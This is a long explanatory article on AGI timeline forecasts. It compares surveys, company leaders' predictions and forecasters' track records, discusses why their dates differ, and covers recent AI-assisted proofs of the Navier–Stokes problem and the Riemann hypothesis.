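| First "weakly general" AI | Pass for human in a conversation by text; work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, with 90% accuracy; beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam; learn to explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| First "general" AI | Pass for human for two hours with judges who try to expose it, using text, images and sound; control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions; average 90% on a broad set of exam questions; solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt | October 2032 |

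About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second.

The "weakly general" tests have conditions that make them harder than they look for the AI of 2026, which has won gold medals at mathematical olympiads. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, but companies train language models on much of the internet, which contains far more. It must also learn the game from the equivalent of no more than 100 hours of play. Companies have little reason to build a system that meets these conditions, so the 2028 date is partly a forecast of when somebody will bother to run the tests.

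The model car is probably the hardest part of the "general" question. A system could do all office work and still fail because it can't handle small metal and plastic parts. The question is stricter than the FRI's about physical skill but much less strict about professional work, since a system could pass all four tests without being as good as the top tenth of lawyers.

The second date has stayed about six years away despite rapid progress in AI. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that in December 2024 the forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031. By July 2026 their median was more than a year later.

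As with Shane Legg's curve after 2025, each year without AGI moves the median later unless new evidence offsets the delay. On Metaculus, the news from 2025 and early 2026 offset only a little of it. Slow progress in robotics could be one reason, because it would delay the resolution of this question however quickly AI improved at mathematics and programming. The July date also came before METR's November report that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled.

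### A small poll from October 2026

A more recent poll gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports these answers:

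| When will AGI arrive? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It is impossible | 3.9% |

The median respondent therefore expected AGI in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. This is weak evidence about researchers in general. The sample is tiny, and anyone who had contributed to an AI paper qualified, even if the paper had not been peer reviewed. Respondents also chose a single period instead of giving probabilities, so the median is the middle of their best guesses and could be earlier than a forecast that allowed for long delays. The definition of AGI probably matters as much as these limitations. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought that existing systems already met it, while existing systems clearly do not meet AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

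Of the 103 respondents, 54 (52.4 percent) also said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, while 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 people must therefore have given both answers. Unless some of them thought that AGI already existed but still needed the discovery, they expected researchers to make that discovery by about 2031.

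## Why do company leaders and surveys give such different dates?

The best-known leaders of AI companies expect AGI by about 2030 or think it has already arrived. The main surveys give dates in the 2040s or later for similar abilities. The table lists the leaders' most recent estimates as of early December 2026. Its last row comes from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of the field.

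| Who | Event | Date | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance by 2028 | An agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Every human mental ability, and physical skill too |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | The event itself |
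| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | Probably by January 2029 (said in 2025) | None |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | A fully automated AI research system | 2028 | The event itself |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Superintelligence | Already here | None |
| State of AI Report | AGI | 2027 | None |

### Where these dates come from

Only Legg gives a probability for his forecast. In September he was still "comfortable" with a 50 percent chance and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported in late November that he had raised his estimate to 65 percent, after two weeks in which researchers published several results obtained with AI. One was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which by then had passed a specialist's main technical checks at MIT. The article doesn't quote Legg, so the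 new figure is less reliable than the old one.

Hassabis changed his date twice in 2026. At Davos in January he said five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. By early June he had told an audience at Stanford "2030 plus or minus a year", as Marcus pointed out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). In October he said he was "updating nearer and nearer", and Tom's Guide put his new estimate at 2028 or 2029.

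The table uses the definition he gave in January, that AGI must have all the mental abilities people have ("and I mean all"), so it would have to produce something like general relativity or invent a new genre of art, as Picasso did. He also wanted it to control a body as well as people do.

Amodei's forecast, also from Davos, is about a much narrower event. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that he thought the industry was six to twelve months from AI that handles most software engineering. In 2025 he was "confident" of very powerful AI within two to three years, as *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports. He calls such AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a description that is hard to test.

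Altman's clearest date is still from 2025, when he said AGI would probably arrive during the current president's term. Late that year he told Alex Kantrowitz in an interview that AGI was "underdefined", and that he wished everyone could agree that "we've sort of whooshed by AGI" and were moving towards superintelligence. The quoted words come from Kantrowitz's summary, which Marcus reproduces. Altman could have used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

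Pachocki's date is also his company's target, so in Armstrong and Sotala's terms it is a plan. OpenAI might miss it because of a pause or a change of priorities, even if he is right about the technology. Musk's entry is the announcement he made in November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The State of AI Report's AGI prediction is just "AGI 2027." The other eight predictions on the list are more specific. One is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research when both have equal time and computing power. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks whether anyone can grade the AGI prediction and notes that the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) both state a definition before forecasting.

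### Do they mean the same thing by AGI?

If different definitions caused the gap, forecasts of the same event should agree. At DeepMind in January, they nearly did. Legg expects "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI follows between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis, whose definition is about as demanding, then expected it between 2031 and 2036. The two men seem to disagree by up to eight years only if his range is compared with the 2028 date for minimal AGI.

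Definitions don't explain Hassabis's more recent forecasts as easily. If he still means by AGI what he meant in January, he has brought his forecast forward by several years in nine months and now expects the harder kind of AGI at least two years before Legg does. He may have adopted a less demanding definition, changed his mind about the technology, or both.

Differences in definition don't explain the FRI panel's later date either. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and doesn't require Einstein-level ability, so the panel should expect AGI earlier than Hassabis does, but its median is about 20 years later than his. Waiting for the panellists to agree adds some delay, but is very unlikely to account for 20 years.

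### Most likely year or median?

When company leaders name a single year, they may mean the most likely one, which is often earlier than the median. If so, their medians could be close to the surveys' medians even though the years they name are earlier.

The typical survey answer could easily lead to such a misunderstanding. The gamma curve that fits the median answers from AI Impacts' 2023 survey (*k* = 1.5, θ = 17) peaks at (*k* − 1) × θ = 8.5 years, in spring 2032. Half of its probability falls within 20 years, by autumn 2043. A researcher with this view could say "about 2032" in an interview and "2043" in a survey.

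However, even the most likely year on the curve has only a 2.8 percent chance, and the median year has a 2.2 percent chance. The three most likely years together have less than a 9 percent chance, so someone with this forecast would not say "2030 plus or minus a year".

Legg's forecast isn't open to this misunderstanding, because he gives a probability. His was 50 percent by 2028 even before the reported increase, while the curve gives about 11 percent by the end of that year. His disagreement with the curve is therefore real, although confusion between modes and medians may explain a good part of the gap for leaders who mention a year in passing.

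### How old are the survey answers?

Opinion in this field can change within weeks. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool, as Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). AI Impacts published its latest survey 21 months after researchers had answered it, so its date of 2042 reflects their views from before either remark.

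The forecast had moved five years earlier in the 14 months before that survey. Continuing at that rate would put it at about 2033 now and close most of the gap, but two surveys are a poor basis for extrapolation. The same rate would also imply that researchers in early 2028 will expect AGI immediately.

The FRI panel is a better test because its answers were recent. According to Lee, the panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results on 2 June. If old answers were the main problem, the panel's date should have been much closer to the company leaders' dates than AI Impacts' date was, but it was eight years later.

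The panel's opinions do change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" had risen from 38 to 53 percent since the first round of questions. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. Hassabis moved his date by one or two years between June and October, and the panel may have moved by a similar amount, which would still leave its date in the late 2040s.

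### Too few people from AI companies?

Surveys might give late dates because they miss the people who build the most capable systems. Of the 277 experts who answered the LEAP panel's second round of questions in 2025, 57 worked in industry, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers from policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Probably fewer than 57 worked at leading AI companies, because "industry" is a broad category.

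Even if all 57 industry experts expected AGI before 2030, the panel's median would fall before then only if about 82 of the other 220 experts, or 37 percent, agreed. Industry's share of the panel therefore can't account for a date as late as 2050. Most of the academics and policy researchers must also expect AGI much later than company leaders do.

The institute could get an earlier date by inviting more employees of AI companies, if they do expect AGI sooner. Wiblin's sources include a 2026 statement that suggests many of them expect fast progress. In it, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development. But the signatories chose themselves, and they were requesting tools to control the pace, not forecasting it. A survey with more company employees also wouldn't show why they expect AGI sooner than academics do.

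### Do insiders know something?

One possible reason is that company staff see new models months before the public does. If so, outsiders who get a look inside the companies should move their forecasts towards the insiders' dates. This happened in November, when the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward within a week of METR's report. But its members already expected AGI early, and METR's evidence doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone who had expected it in 2050 to choose an earlier date.

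A lead of a few months is also too short to explain a gap of 20 years. Legg was forecasting AGI in the 2020s before today's language models existed, and he has barely changed his forecast since. In a 2023 podcast interview, he repeated that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, but said he wouldn't be surprised if it hadn't happened by then, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who no longer works at an AI company, gives dates at least as early as most people who do.

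Knowing next year's test results might not bring forecasters much closer to agreeing on a date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Some forecasters disagree mainly about what the results mean. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, considers benchmark scores a fairly good measure of progress towards it. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. He thinks the scores are a much weaker measure, so seeing them a year early would have given him little reason to change his date.

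### Does it pay to predict AGI soon?

Companies that raise money to build AGI benefit when investors think it is near. *The Economist* suspected that people make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). At Davos, Hassabis was asked about his competitor Altman's wish to declare AGI already passed, and he said that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term". Benaich says in *The State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013 (Benaich, 2026), so he too gains if people believe "AGI 2027".

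Money doesn't seem to be the main reason company leaders give earlier dates. Kokotajlo also gives an early date, though he has no AI product to promote. If money were the main reason, leaders would rarely postpone their dates, but Amodei moved his forecast later between 2025 and early 2026, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which compares forecasters who have published at least two dates. Legg settled on 2025 a decade before he co-founded DeepMind, so he can't have chosen that date to attract investors to the company.

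Leaders can also have other reasons to exaggerate. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis admitted using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may be right that they should, but listeners therefore can't treat everything he says about AGI as a plain estimate. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused company heads who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would keep out competitors. If people can attribute both the optimism and the warnings to money, the accusation doesn't help much in judging a date.

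In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years also took up to three times as long, AGI would arrive by about 2035. This stretches Todd's result, since people who are good at predicting the next six months can still be hopeless at predicting the next ten years. But commercial exaggeration of the size he found would explain only a few years of the gap.

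### Do forecasters copy one another?

Many of the people who expect AGI soon know each other, read the same blogs and have worked at the same few companies. If they influence one another, they should change their forecasts together, sometimes without much new evidence.

Forecasters' dates do move together. In FutureSearch's comparison, most forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, several then moved to later ones, and everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The author admits to having a feeling about the direction of the next revision. That is a warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month already has a reason to choose one today.

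A reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed the same pattern in Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, two researchers at Open Philanthropy who had estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them had moved. Cotra said she changed hers largely because she had thought and talked about the subject more. Both accounts could be true, since she was presumably talking to the people whose opinions had moved.

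People who see the same new model may also change their minds independently. The excitement of December 2025 followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found was the first agent they could trust with a substantial project. But Wiblin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising steadily and fast since September 2024, through the gloom of that autumn and the excitement afterwards. The mood changed far more than the measured progress did. The index may not capture when agents became reliable enough to be useful, but that can't explain why people were so gloomy while it was rising.

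Academics have shared beliefs too. Fisher and Severini cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that the "vast majority" of researchers in universities and industry were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook. An academic who predicted AGI within five years would have risked looking foolish then, as someone at an AI company might today by predicting it in fifty. Shared beliefs explain quite well why each group is more united than the evidence justifies, but they don't show which group is right.

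The belief may also be self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe in it. A chief executive who expects AGI in 2029 will buy chips and hire researchers accordingly, while a survey respondent who expects it in 2050 has no such influence.

### Are surveys any more scientific?

Fisher and Severini think that the disagreement is mostly about history, and that technical knowledge can't settle it. Anyone who forecasts a transformation has to take a position on three questions:

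1. Can a machine be intelligent, and how would anyone know?
2. How far can people reasonably extend a trend into the future?
3. As technology advances, do new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles, at the same rate or more slowly?

Forecasters have been wrong both when they extended trends and when they expected growth to level off. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the repeated doubling of coal output to propose a "Law of Acceleration", which he later applied to thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who expects growth to level off, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and predicted that it would settle at about 72 percent, though he said the figure was only notional. Internet use in the United States is now around 92 percent and still rising.

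They argue that surveys conceal such assumptions, and give Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and instead used expert surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the polls' organisers had run, and were probably more open to the idea of a singularity than most researchers. The survey gave these respondents' beliefs about history "an air of scientific credibility".

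The criticism fits that survey better than the later ones. AI Impacts chooses people by where they publish, whether or not they are interested in the singularity. Its respondents also expect human-level AI more than a decade later than Kurzweil does, which would be odd if they were mainly repeating him. They may have other unexamined beliefs about history, such as that technology always takes longer than its inventors think.

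AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how widely researchers disagree, which a single forecast such as "AGI 2027" can't show. A survey can also include the wider range of people that Fisher and Severini want to hear from, as the FRI panel partly does. But averaging hundreds of opinions doesn't turn them into a measurement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five kinds of expert, each with different weaknesses, and found none of their forecasts reliable enough to establish that AGI is near or to rule it out.

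### Three forecasts under one definition

FutureSearch uses this definition: AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The definition suits most of these forecasts, though its author admits that it is a stretch for some. Here it is applied to forecasts from a company leader, an independent forecaster and a survey.

| Forecaster | Original forecast | Median under the common definition |
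|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI: 50% by 2028, reportedly now 65% | 2028 to 2034 |
| Scott Alexander | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027 | 2029 or 2030 |
| FRI's experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists: median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 2042 to 2050 |

The common definition asks for more than Legg's minimal AGI and less than his full AGI, so his date should fall between the two.

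Alexander's definition, from Astral Codex Ten, is close to the common one, but he gave a 25 percent chance instead of a median. If the chance per year stays constant, reaching 50 percent takes 2.4 times as long as reaching 25 percent (ln 2/ln(4/3)). Counting from sometime in 2026, that would put his median in 2029 or 2030. It would be later if he expects the yearly chance to fall.

The FRI's date needs the largest adjustment. Its standard for AGI is higher, so we subtract six years, the longest gap Legg expects between minimal and full AGI. Subtracting two more for the time the panel needs to agree gives 2042. This may be too early. Lee notes that the panel's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as a person, while the common definition requires it to be cheaper, and correcting for this would make the date later.

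Legg and the FRI panel were originally 22 years apart. The middles of their new ranges, 2031 and 2046, are still 15 years apart, so definitions account for roughly a third of the gap. Even the closest ends of the ranges differ by eight years. Alexander's date is very close to Legg's, although he doesn't work for an AI company, which is evidence against commercial interest as the main explanation for the rest of the gap. Shared beliefs could still explain it, because he helped to write *AI 2027* and moves in the same circle as many of the other early forecasters.

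Dropping the condition that AGI is recognised this century puts the panel's original median at about 2063 and widens the gap with Legg under the common definition from 15 years to about 28.

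## Whose forecasts have been most accurate so far?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes. But many AGI forecasters have also predicted things a year or two ahead, such as test scores and company revenue, and researchers can already check some of those predictions. In 2025 and 2026, most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics. The predictions about jobs that turned out wrong mostly overestimated AI's effect.

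Short-term forecasts help test long-term ones only if people who disagree about the long term also disagree about the short term. Suppose Dana expects AGI in 2030, Emil expects it in 2050, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. Dana gives a 60 percent chance that AI will pass a certain test this year, and Emil gives 20 percent. If AI passes, the reader should consider Dana's view three times as likely as Emil's, or 75 percent against 25. If both had said 60 percent, the result would give the reader no reason to prefer either view.

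### The older record

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first won a match against the world champion in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested two popular beliefs about predictions of AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

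Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die, and found no cluster of predictions shortly before that year. Such a cluster would have supported the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people place the event just within their own lifetime, perhaps because they hope to see it. The writer Kevin Kelly named the law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

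The other belief, that human-level AI is always about 20 years away, held up better. More than a third of the forecasters chose a date 15 to 25 years after their forecast. If people choose such a date whatever the state of the technology, the date contains no information about AI. Later forecasts don't fit the pattern well, though. The expected wait in the AI Impacts surveys has more than halved since 2016, and several company leaders now say two or three years.

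Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, which people still cite as proof that experts have no special knowledge of the subject. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. The column that seemed to mark experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Because of this error, their study doesn't show whether experts predict better than non-experts.

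### Test scores and revenue

Recent forecasts are easier to score because they name a test and a date. Epoch AI compared survey forecasts of AI test results for 2025 with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills. It was about 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

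The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel, which Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025, did worse. In his October 2026 review, Todd compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened since. The table combines his figures with FRI's for METR's 80 percent time horizon.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Panel | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
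| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Well below Todd's on average, in all three groups | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | Superforecasters $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

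The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.

The time-horizon forecasts suggest how the panel went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. It would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, the long-run average, or 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months, the more recent rate. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were very close to the slower trend, while Todd's was close to the faster one. METR published the 3.1-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview less than three weeks after the survey opened.

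Todd made a similar mistake in his earlier forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the previous year's faster progress would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

He also says he misjudged the shape of the curve. On many tests, scores climb slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as they approach 100 percent. Suppose a system's odds of solving a problem double every three months. A score of 2 percent grows to 14 percent after nine months and 57 percent after eighteen. A straight line through the first two scores would give only 26 percent. Low scores on a new test are therefore easy to mistake for slow progress.

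Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts came somewhat closer, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This order is not very stable, because on the time horizon the superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts'. The superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon has doubled every seven months since METR's May result, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

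Todd's record was good, but it is a small sample that he scored himself. Two of his five formal forecasts were much too low, and he counts the other three as within the range he gave. All five depend on how fast AI improves, so they are not independent tests. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress would have done well over these 18 months, whether or not they had good reasons.

### The institute's own assessment

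The FRI concluded in a 2026 report that recent test results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers an earlier tournament, held in 2022, on threats to humanity, including AI. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, and their typical score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

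However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules would do less well in a field where trends break often. Extending the trend would still have worked well for AI in 2025 and 2026, but only if one used the recent trend.

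### How accurate was AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month scenario, so it can be compared with what actually happened. In early 2026 the group estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in 2025. By August its estimate was 70 to 90 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 70 to 90 percent, they would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. However, the scenario speeds up in 2027, so these percentages may not hold.

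Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

The scenario did worst on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, with a self-assigned grade of only 17 percent. In an essay, Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and objected that the overall grade of 65 percent came mainly from things like test scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice.

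Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the figure is easy to misread. After publishing the scenario, they decided that they had overestimated the uplift of April 2025, when the story starts. They nevertheless measured progress from their original starting figure. Here is an invented example of what this does:

- The scenario starts with AI making research 20 percent faster and expects 50 percent after ten months, a rise of 30 points.
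- After ten months the true figure is 25 percent. Measured from 20 percent, it has risen by 5 points, or 17 percent of what the authors expected.
- If the true figure at the start was 5 percent, it has really risen by 20 points, or two thirds of what they expected.

Kokotajlo says that uplift has grown at roughly the expected rate from a lower start. This is a reasonable defence of the authors' forecast of the trend, but it means they were wrong about how useful AI already was when they wrote the scenario, which should have been the easiest part to get right. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the authors had to guess both values. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, they put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimate moved from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year, so it is not yet precise enough to grade anyone's forecasts.

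The scenario's company valuations also looked too high at first. The authors estimated that actual valuations were rising at 44 percent of the predicted pace, but by spring 2026 Lifland thought they were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion predicted for the leading company.

### Mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who expected it soon. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

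AI systems have since produced proofs about two problems on the list, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. Real fluids can't, so the equations would then fail to describe them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the answer is yes. About 10,000 AI agents working together found a proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it.

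Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, but that the result is still subject to further scrutiny. OpenAI's own model translated the proof into Lean, but the company published the files, and anyone can run the check again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

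There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI solved the right problem. In its proof, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The official problem allows this force, but most experts leave it out of the equations. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* warned that some of them may therefore see the result as a loophole, and that it is unclear whether the method can work without the force.

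On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown with no outside force. One step depends on numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody else could fully check the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the inputs for which a certain function equals zero, and these determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A computer can confirm that such code proves something, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, which volunteers completed within about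 a day:

1. The code uses the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts in number theory had already examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separate proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

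The proof could be wrong only if all of these programs missed the same error, which is very unlikely. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland, a specialist at MIT, finished his own technical tests by 27 November and found no major problem. But no human yet fully understands the proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

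The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a Millennium Prize for any of this work. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) describes the Riemann proof as "found and formally verified" but still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes.

| Result | Checked by computer | Checked by people | Clay Institute |
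|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by many outsiders with independent programs | Experts confirmed the statement, but nobody fully understands the proof | Calls it formally verified; no decision on the prize |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version that Alpöge also claims | The outside certificate does not cover it | No confirmation yet | No ruling |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Yes, by OpenAI, which published the files | Less thoroughly than the Riemann proof | "Apparently" settled (September); "claims" (December) |
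| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Not fully possible until the data file appears | No outside confirmation yet | No ruling |

The Riemann proof alone makes the survey's median date of 2054 look about 28 years too late. People did help, and a strict judge might object to that. Alpöge pointed Claude towards a promising approach, although he says Claude often "outpaced" him, and OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and combined the agents' best ideas. But few of the respondents who said 2054 can have expected even this much by 2026.

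Still, a forecaster who assumed the same chance every year, reaching 50 percent in 2054, would have put the chance of a solution by the end of 2026 at about 4.5 percent. One such surprise could be bad luck, but that is harder to believe when the same kind of forecaster was also too low on FrontierMath, programming tests and the time horizon.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters who expected AI to transform work within a year or two, as some did for 2025, have done badly. Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far, and says most forecasters, including him, expected none by now. So only a vocal minority overestimated the effect on jobs, while nearly everyone underestimated AI's test scores.

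It is too early to judge some of the gloomiest forecasts about jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period doesn't end until 2030, and even then it may be impossible to prove him wrong, because he said only that this "could" happen.

Kokotajlo made the same kind of error about politics. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI propaganda becomes a serious problem. He has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared.

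Forecasts made before today's models show the same difference between tests and effects. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. The author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

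The economic forecasts of 2025 and 2026 don't all fit this pattern. By July, the companies' revenue had already beaten the superforecasters' estimate. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent. But AI use and spending are still small compared with the whole economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of one percent of world output, so it could grow tenfold and still be hard to see in the growth figures. Second Thoughts describes the revenue as enormous for such a young technology, but small for AI as capable as the test scores imply.

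### Does accuracy on tests carry over to AGI?

Someone who predicts next year's AI test scores well may still be wrong about AGI by decades. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI early predicted the 2025 scores about as well as people who expected it late, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's long-range view.

Forecasters still have to judge what an AI that gets 94 percent on FrontierMath can do outside the test, and whether it can do a whole job. Tests also stop being informative quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years, and that some test questions leak into the training data. FrontierMath will soon stop distinguishing the best models, so forecasters will have to move to another test and guess again what its scores mean.

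Mathematics is the best example of test scores that carried over to research. Todd had expected a larger gap between FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and research that needs new ideas, but AI went from one to the other within about a year. This is evidence against people who dismissed the scores as a trick. But the same progress may not extend to managing a hospital or setting a company's strategy, because a computer can't check that work as it can check a proof.

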